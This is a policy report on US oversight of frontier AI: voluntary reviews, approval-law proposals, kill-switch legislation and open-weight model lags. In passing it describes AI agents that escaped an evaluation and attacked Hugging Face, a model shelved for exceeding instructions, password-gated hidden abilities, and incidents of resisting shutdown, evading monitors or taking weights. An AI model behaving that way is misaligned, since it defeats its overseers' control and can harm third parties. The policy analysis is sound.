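On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. They define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents, without instruction, take significant actions that get around the limits their operator has set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A separate term covers near misses. Some of the behaviour OpenAI noticed in May, weeks before that attack, would probably have met one of these definitions. The practices recommend that companies notify the government, but don't require it. CAISI, by then renamed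 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

At least some information now reaches officials before the public. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American AI companies had told them about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems, which protects people who still rely on them but prevents independent experts from checking the conclusion.

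### When a voluntary review works like a licence

A review is legally voluntary if a company can refuse it without penalty. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He said BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of a company that ignores the path set out in the June order, and that companies now know this. A developer therefore has to weigh the delay from a review against the chance of a suspension if it refuses.

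Suppose a review would delay a launch by only five days, because the company can use the rest of the 30 days to prepare. If refusing might lead to a 19-day suspension like Fable's, refusal causes a longer delay on average once the chance of a suspension exceeds 5 ÷ 19, or about 26%. If the review would delay the launch by the full 30 days, even a certain 19-day suspension would be shorter. But Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so Anthropic could not know that the suspension would last only 19 days. The threat is powerful largely because it has no fixed limit. A company that feared a 120-day suspension would accept a 30-day delay if it thought the chance of that suspension was above 25%.

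Cooperating with the government doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid the threat either. Anthropic says it let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but it still received the letter. A company can't rely on a completed review as permission the way it could rely on a licence.

Licence applicants usually also get published criteria, a decision with reasons and a way to appeal. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry had begun to wish for a return to the kind of regulation President Biden favoured. One possible reason is that formal rules also limit the regulator.

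Informal pressure can also weaken testing. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can lead to restrictions. The government would then be less likely to detect a danger, even as its power to act on one grew. The think tank wants BIS to restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding, and emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. These rules would make the process more predictable, but a company with bad test results would still have a reason to withhold them from CAISI. The Atlantic Council therefore also wants the triggers for review not to depend on information that companies volunteer.

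### Which claims can outsiders check?

Critics say the criteria are secret, and by mid-October they were. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Developers can't predict from public information whether their next model will be covered, and customers can't tell whether a model they depend on might become unavailable.

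Defenders of secrecy usually argue that published criteria would help adversaries, who could learn which abilities American agencies worry about and which they have trouble detecting. A developer could also train a model to score just below a known threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but points out that the government has long published export thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its methods secret. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a company may be able to lower a model's test score without making the model less dangerous, while shortening an encryption key always makes it weaker. Nobody yet knows how much harm publishing the AI criteria would do, since the government has not tried it. Publishing only the types of ability that trigger a review would carry less risk than also publishing the tasks or passing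 scores.

Defenders also argue that voluntary review is quick. The restricted phase of GPT-5.6 took about two weeks, well under 30 days, and officials acted on Fable within days of its release. Congress, meanwhile, had not passed any of the bills that would make review mandatory. But OpenAI had shown officials its models before the two weeks began, and it is not public how long before. De Mooy notes that the order doesn't define when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends. She would allow release at the end of the period unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

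The charge of political favouritism is harder to judge. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Three months later, another department took Anthropic's newest models offline over abilities that, according to Anthropic, rival models shared. That sequence is a fair reason for suspicion. However, officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, though by request rather than by order. They may also have been more worried about Fable because of what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to see how the government assessed similar models from different companies.

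Access lists raise the same concern on a smaller scale. De Mooy counted roughly 100 approved organisations in August and found no published rules for choosing them. A security firm on the list can offer its customers protection that unlisted competitors can't, so even an honest official's choices would affect which firms win business.

The most important question about the reviews is whether they have prevented any harm, and it is also the hardest to answer from outside. No public evidence shows that a foreign intelligence service misused Fable 5 in its three days on the market, or that one would have done so later. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results simply because they trust an institution. De Mooy suggests publishing yearly figures for the number of models reviewed,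 the length of each review and the outcome. These figures would show whether reviews are as quick as their defenders claim and how often they end in a restriction, without revealing any test tasks.

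## How would a mandatory approval rule work, and what speaks against it?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 only after its release, and without published criteria. An approval rule would make developers wait for permission before release, and could set the criteria, required evidence and deadlines in advance. No law in force does this for dangerous capabilities, so the best guides are recent proposals and the approval rules for medicines and aircraft.

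### From consultation to monitoring

The most detailed plan is Salvador's *Certified Safe*, which adapts the process the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft. Salvador imagines a new federal agency for AI and divides its work into five phases. The developer needs the agency's agreement to move to the next phase.

In the first phase, the developer consults the agency while still designing the model. They discuss which features would be hard to prove safe, and the developer reports how much computation it plans to use. Normally only models above 10^26 FLOP continue past this phase, though the agency can include a smaller one with an unusual design.

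The developer then applies for permission to train. The application must describe the model, the training timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predict, within stated margins, how well the model will score at a series of checkpoints. A board of officials and independent experts examines the reasoning. Companies have a reason to predict accurately, because overestimating the scores means paying for security they don't need, and underestimating them risks a pause in training.

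During training, inspectors compare the checkpoint scores with the predictions. The board can pause a run if, for example, the model matches the best existing ones with only a third of its training done. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release and a plan for testing whether the model meets them. In aviation, such requirements can be very exact. For example, an airliner's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 because of its unusual design.

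After training, the developer runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own. If the model falls short, the developer can supply more evidence, retrain the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower release. A model that fails the requirements for public use might still be approved for use by a few vetted companies.

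If the agency approves the model, it issues a document that lists where and how the company may use it. Any other use is illegal, including inside the company. In the last phase, the company has to retest the model as better tools appear, report incidents and near misses, and admit inspectors. The agency can suspend or revoke its approval.

Salvador grades 13 possible difficulties and considers five of them serious enough to prevent the scheme from working without much more research. Three of these are that companies might use unapproved models in secret, that compute thresholds go out of date, and that the United States might lose its lead in AI because of the process. The other two are that nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, or how to prove reliably that a model meets them. These two are the hardest to work around, because an agency that can't solve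 them could follow every step of the process and still approve a dangerous model.

### Choices that make a rule strict or lenient

Two laws could both require approval and still differ greatly in strength. The table shows the choices that matter most.

| Choice | Stricter version | More lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The authority must show that it is dangerous |
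| Tester | The authority, or someone it chooses | The developer, or someone it hires |
| Threshold | Low, so that more models need approval | High, so that only the largest or most capable do |
| Missed deadline | The model waits until the authority decides | The developer may release the model |
| Changes to a model | Retraining, new tools and wider access can all require a new review | Only a new model requires a review |
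| Appeals | The model stays off the market during an appeal | The developer may release it until a court decides |

The burden of proof matters most when the tests are inconclusive. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%. If the developer has to show that the chance is below 5%, the model stays off the market. If the authority instead has to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the developer can release it on the same evidence.

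A developer that runs its own tests can also cheat. *Certified Safe* cites Volkswagen, which put software in 11 million vehicles that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in 2015, when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. A developer could similarly train a model to hide its abilities unless a request contains a password, or get one model approved and release another. An authority therefore has to check that the model it is given is the one the company trained and will release.

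Overly strict rules on changing a model can do harm. If a company discovers a way around its filters and has to wait 30 days for permission to fix it, attackers have 30 days to use it. Salvador would let the company make such a fix while the model stays in use, if it notifies the agency and repeats some of the tests.

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill of this kind on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, their American AI Security Act would have the Commerce Department write rules for "covered" models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety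 tests and planned use.

The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

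Gottheimer said in June that the president's executive order "lacks real teeth" because it was purely voluntary (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His bill would be much stronger than the order, but the deadline rule could weaken it considerably. The developer has to wait only until the deadline, so in practice the NSA has at most 60 days to find a problem.

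American drug law once had a similar rule. Under the 1938 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object to a new drug, and if it did nothing, the company could sell it. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, doubted the safety of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept telling the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. By the time doctors discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, she had kept it off the American market for more than a year. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it.

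Kelsey succeeded because she could restart the review period. An AI law that lets developers release a model when the agency misses its deadline needs a similar provision. For example, the 30 days could begin only when the NSA has the final version of the model and everything it needs to test it. But if every model had to wait indefinitely for approval, an understaffed or hostile agency could block a model by doing nothing. A fair compromise would be to let the agency extend the deadline if it names the missing evidence, and to let the developer challenge the extension before a judge.

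The bill also has gaps that a deadline would not fix. Its reviews apply before release, so they would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The abilities it lists also don't clearly include a tendency to exceed instructions, which was OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

By early December the bill was with two House committees. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but President Trump could still veto what they pass.

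### Other plans, and the case for none

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a regulator in a June 2026 essay. Financial Express reported that he considered the risks "clearly here" and wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and the ability to speed up research that makes the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei compared this to the rules for aircraft and medicines, which don't leave the public to rely on the manufacturer's word.

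In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body instead of a new federal agency. TechCentral compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would pay for the new body, but most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body to start work by the end of the year, much sooner than Congress is likely to create an agency.

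Hassabis's plan would let testers learn from their mistakes before a failed test could block a model, but it may never become compulsory. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that comparable international bodies worked because members faced consequences for ignoring them. Under voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis would also exempt start-ups, although a small company that builds on a larger one's work could release a dangerous model too.

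According to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require an advanced system to meet set safety criteria before it reached consumers. The senators would put the Energy Department in charge, which runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has long experience of secret weapons research. Outside experts would take part in the tests. The law's strictness would depend largely on the criteria.

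The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would require developers to assess their models continually, report incidents and submit to independent audits, but they would not need permission to release a model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

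That power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so the bill goes further than most approval rules in one respect. But the government would bear the burden of proof. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's response leaders did not understand in early July what their agents were doing, so Commerce could hardly have shown that a catastrophe was imminent.

In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which shows how the auditing might work. Developers would publish safety frameworks, and independent organisations under Commerce's supervision would audit them, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The draft would also have put a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)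 notes that Illinois has the closest state equivalent to these audits.

The two lawmakers may now stop working together. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the Act itself. Her version adds audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

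| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, if it finishes its review in time | Before two House committees |
| Amodei's regulator | Qualified third parties | The federal government | Proposal |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body itself, with industry funding | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass | Proposal, with support from several chief executives |
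| AI Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department, with outside experts | The Energy Department, through its safety criteria | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Introduced in June 2026, under revision |

Opponents of licensing reject any version in which a model needs permission. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". President Trump's June order ruled out using its review as a licence. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, and has encouraged it to police itself. On this view, a slow approval process would let China catch up and would put officials in charge of decisions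 that engineers understand better.

This position would be consistent if the government left releases to the companies, but the same administration took Fable 5 offline. If officials will step in when they are worried enough, companies are still under government control without an approval law, but they can't know the rules beforehand.

Congress is far from choosing among these plans. In December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law or whether federal rules should override state rules.

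### What a drug trial can measure

Approval would be less reliable for AI than it is for medicines. In a large drug trial, researchers randomly assign thousands of patients to the drug or an alternative, then count outcomes they defined in advance. If none of 3,000 patients taking the drug suffers a particular side effect, the researchers can be 95% confident that it would affect fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar people. This result applies to future users because the trial patients resemble them and pharmacies sell the same compound that the researchers tested.

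A tester can just as easily send 3,000 harmful requests to an AI model. If the model refuses them all, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 1,000, but only for requests drawn in the same way. Attackers instead keep changing the wording of a request until it works, then share it with others, so even a very rare failure can become common. Customers may also connect the model to tools it didn't have during the test.

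In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell describe an "inapposite mapping" between AI and the "world of large samples and well-defined risks" where approval regulation works (quoted in *Certified Safe*). The FDA can use decades of data on similar drugs to estimate how likely a drug is to cause heart problems. There is no comparable record of the harm that AI models cause.

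Aviation is a better comparison in one way, because certifying an aircraft means testing a complex machine rather than a compound. But engineers understand why a wing breaks, and the FAA can even limit the expected number of casualties from a commercial rocket launch to 0.0001, or an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Nobody can convert a model's score on a hacking test into a comparable estimate of harm. Many aviation rules also guard against known failures, whereas the worst failure of an AI model may be unlike anything that has happened before.

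A reasonable reply is that drug regulation also began with poor evidence. Congress passed the 1938 law after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. For the next 24 years, companies had to show that new drugs were safe, but not that they worked. Drug testing improved partly because companies needed good evidence to sell their products. Salvador expects an approval rule to improve AI tests in the same way, and suggests that early requirements could state broad principles and become more exact with experience.

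That is a good argument for starting before the tests are perfect, but AI regulators won't have 24 years. The comparison supports giving an agency the same kinds of power, such as inspecting companies and recalling products. It doesn't justify trusting an approved model as much as people trust an approved medicine.

### Delay

Critics of approval rules also object that a review delays a model's benefits. That loss can be weighed against the harm the review prevents. If a new model would bring the public 10 million dollars a day in benefits beyond those of older models, a 30-day review would cost 300 million dollars. If one model in 50 would otherwise cause 50 billion dollars of harm, and a review prevents half of that on average, the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × 50 billion = 500 million dollars per model, so the review is worth its cost. A 60-day review would cost 600 million dollars,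 so it would have to prevent more than 60% of the harm to be worth it.

These numbers are fictional, and nobody knows how common dangerous models really are. They show that the length of a review matters about as much as whether there is one. Regulators can shorten the wait by planning the tests during training, as in Salvador's scheme, instead of after the model is finished.

They can also give defenders early access. If selected security teams receive the model when the 60-day review starts, and their work accounts for half of the model's benefit, the review costs only 300 million dollars. Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos Preview. But each early user is another possible source of leaks, so only a few can be included, and other companies will still have to wait.

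### A shortage of testers

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, according to *Certified Safe*. An AI agency would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. A 2020 survey that Salvador cites found that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. Nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates now go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway (2026) in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

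Salvador replies that an agency would need fewer experts because it would handle few models. That was plausible in 2024, when he wrote that developers released a new generation every one to two years. It is much less plausible now, since Anthropic alone finished three unreleased models between July and October.

Suppose five developers each submit a new or substantially modified model every six weeks. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have an average of 5 × 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 3.6 reviews in progress, and if each took 60 days, about 7.1. With ten people on each review, the agency would need between 36 and 71 testers, plus staff to build new tests and cover busy periods. Under the American AI Security Act, if a shortage of testers left reviews unfinished, developers could release their models anyway.

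Money is probably not the main obstacle. The Great American AI Act would authorise 100 million dollars a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Half of that would pay for 100 specialists at 500,000 dollars each. Companies could also contribute. In 2024, manufacturers' fees covered slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for the safety of medical products.

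Recruiting 100 such people is harder. Amodei's plan avoids this problem by using outside testing organisations, which can work for several clients and pay market salaries. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer objects that these organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Both have a point. An agency could have outsiders run most of the tests, while cleared officials handle the secret ones and repeat a sample of the rest.

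### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it supervises. The risk is high in AI because the companies know more about their models than anyone else. Hatheway objected to an early plan for the White House review because the companies under review would help to design it. She prefers a network of independent research institutes with their own computers and stable funding. Wheeler similarly complains that Hassabis's plan "solves the companies' problems" while letting governments appear to be acting.

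Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much harm regulatory capture can do under an approval rule. The company persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the aircraft from one requirement, and during certification it hid what it knew about an unsafe system. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing later paid more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge. An AI agency would depend even more on what companies told it, at least in its first years.

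A company that needs frequent approvals also depends on the agency. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has strong reasons to behave well toward the regulator that will judge its next product. Salvador thinks the same would be true of AI companies, whose models fall behind within a year. Boeing, by contrast, rarely needs approval for an entirely new aircraft. Fast releases therefore give an agency more influence over companies, though they also strain its staff.

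Approval can also favour large companies by burdening small ones. Salvador considers this a minor problem, because a compute threshold exempts anyone who can't afford a huge training run. But as training gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold and face a process designed for the largest. Imposing lighter duties just above the threshold and requiring full approval only for the most capable models would reduce the burden on smaller companies.

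### Political misuse

A mandatory approval rule would let officials pressure companies by threatening to refuse a licence. A president could use that power to punish a company that criticised him, or to make a model give more convenient answers. TechCentral quotes the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned after the Fable 5 shutdown that export controls had become a tool against any company "that becomes inconvenient".

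Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would review Anthropic's next models. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over military use. Even if the NSA's testers were scrupulous, Anthropic would have reason to doubt a bad result, and the public would find it hard to tell who was right.

Supporters of a statute reply that officials already have this power and that a law could limit it. An agency that must publish its criteria, give written reasons and meet a deadline has less room for favouritism than an official who can simply send a letter. A quick appeal would also help, because an ordinary court case could easily outlast a model's commercial life. A right to sue is of little use unless a judge can rule within weeks.

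But a new law would restrain officials only if it also limited their existing powers. TechCentral notes that Hassabis's proposed standards body would leave export controls as they are, so the government could approve a model through one process and then remove it through export controls. Congress could prevent this by letting the Commerce Department restrict an approved model only if there is new evidence.

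### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think model approval rests on a mistake. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful depends mostly on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. Making the model refuse would also stop the salesman, so the best defences against fraud, such as email filters, are outside the model. If they are right, an agency can't certify a model as safe, because whether it is safe depends on who uses it.

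This is a strong objection to requiring approval to prevent everyday harms such as fraud, but a weaker one for abilities that overwhelm the outside defences. If a new model can find thousands of unknown software flaws, releasing it gives attackers that ability on the same day as defenders, who need time to repair the flaws. An agency can usefully ask how much more an attacker could do with such a model than with the tools already available.

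An agency can also limit its approval of a model to a particular use with particular safeguards, as in Salvador's scheme. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but under that scheme they would have needed separate approvals because one was for the public and the other for a few trusted partners.

An agency still can't foresee every use. Daniel Ho of Stanford University warns that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and wants lawmakers to combine it with reports of harm after release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but no standing system for reporting incidents. The Energy Department could therefore approve a model and have no regular way to learn of dangerous uses discovered later.

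## What can still be done after release, or about models from abroad?

After release, far more people use a model than any test could involve, so evidence of its dangers can build up quickly. The developer of a hosted model can still restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights.

### What checks after release can find

| Check | What it can reveal that a test before release can't | If the developer hosts the model | If the weights are open |
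|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of use | How people actually misuse the model | The developer can block them | Nobody can monitor private copies |
| Incident reports | Failures in customers' own systems | An authority can warn others and press for a fix | Victims can report harm, but a fix won't reach every copy |
| Renewed tests | Abilities that come from new tools or further training | The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model | Anyone can run the tests, but nobody can withdraw the model |
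| Order to suspend | Nothing by itself | The developer limits the model or switches it off | Commercial hosts may obey, but private users can ignore it |
| Liability | Internal records that a lawsuit brings to light | A court can award damages or order changes | A court first has to identify the model and reach its developer |

Monitoring after release can find failures that are too rare for testing to catch reliably. If a model's safeguards fail for one harmful request in 100,000, testers who send 3,000 such requests have only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. If the public sends a million harmful requests a month, the safeguards will fail about ten times a month, and the developer can study those cases. But its staff first have to find them, and a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless request in 100,000 would raise 10,000 false alarms for every billion harmless requests.

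The developer's monitors may not detect failures that occur after a customer connects the model to a bank's or hospital's software, so someone has to report them. In late June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents involving their models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

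Requiring new tests only after a model is modified would miss some dangers, because users can do more with the same weights as tools improve. A regulator could also require tests at fixed intervals, for example every three months while the model is on sale.

Liability works more slowly, since a case usually starts after the harm. It can still affect decisions before release if a company expects to pay for its mistakes. The effect is weakest for the largest harms. If a model could cause 50 billion dollars of damage and its developer could pay only 10 billion, liability would give the developer a financial reason to account for only a fifth of the harm.

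### The AI Kill Switch Act

When Commerce intervened over Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that officials need options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face.

The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets two main tests for coverage. First, developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Second, the company that operates it must offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

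The revenue test could leave out the newest models. If each model counts as a separate system, one that goes on sale in June has no revenue from the previous year and stays outside the law until at least January. By then the company may have replaced it. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, and it could avoid this problem by counting a whole family of models as one system.

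Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to suspend individual users, cut off all access and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of learning of it. Such an incident occurs when a system

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down,
- hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism,
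- does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of damage, or
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

Only the third kind requires harm, and its thresholds are much lower than California's for catastrophic risk. The department could therefore step in after a warning sign. But it must first determine that an incident has occurred, so an alarming test result would not be enough. The discovery of a jailbreak, which led to the Fable 5 suspension, probably wouldn't count either.

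After consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order action in proportion to the incident, such as slowing the system down, suspending some users or shutting the system off. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn its users and confirm that it had obeyed the order, and the department would check that it had.

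A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Under the American AI Security Act, a missed deadline favours the developer. The difference is reasonable, because under the Kill Switch Act something has already gone wrong. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington, but the draft sets no deadline for the court's decision.

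Fines could reach 2 million dollars a day, or 20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of 50 billion dollars takes in about 137 million a day, so it could afford to pay the higher fine for some time. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which may matter more to a company that would rather pay than comply.

The Act might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the Act covers systems offered to third parties. The attack began in an internal evaluation, and an unreleased prototype carried out most of it.

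The first point can be disputed, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the evaluation still qualified. Some exclusion is sensible, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose and would otherwise have to report every successful test. Congress could specify that the exclusion stops applying as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test, and could extend the law to models that companies use only internally.

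By late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass, he will be better placed to promote a new version, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some tentative support for preparing shutdown powers in advance. The only responses needed in the most extreme scenarios but not in less severe catastrophes were ways of containing computing power, models, their deployment or infrastructure. The researchers also judged existing institutions less ready for a loss of control than for biological or cyber threats.

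### Kimi K3 and the limits of withdrawal

Shutdown powers do little about open weights from abroad, such as those of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot made the model available on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August.

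They found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's code into an attack. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 achieved in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models achieved in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

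The agencies had tested the model before the planned publication date, but neither had authority over Moonshot, so neither government could have prevented publication even if the July result had been more worrying. The company has since published the weights, TechInformed reports.

Open weights also have benefits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change. Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, and government testers can examine a published model without asking permission.

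### How far behind are open models?

A rule that binds only the leading companies delays a dangerous capability until someone the rule doesn't cover publishes a comparable model. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Its researchers compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, they took the best open model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

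The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated its index many times with resampled scores and counted an open model as a match if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Even that could be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release some of their best models.

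In AISI's direct tests of cyber skills, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In The Last Ones, a network simulation, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in this field has narrowed. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

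Kimi K3's weights were due to be published about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. Kimi K3 was further behind in average progress, reaching step 17, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a model more than five months older. But an attacker who can keep trying may care more about the first success than the average, especially if attempts are cheap. AISI calculates that a full-length attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

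Newer estimates are similar or shorter. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put open models' lag at about 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla also calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models doubled every four months, as several other estimates suggest, it would take about 14 years, so these figures can't show whether the gap will close.

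The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on a fixed index. In December, Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reported that the lag in his data is mostly two to six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newer model, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights were released. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring the lag only when an open model is released gives the lowest value, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Epoch's daily average avoids this.

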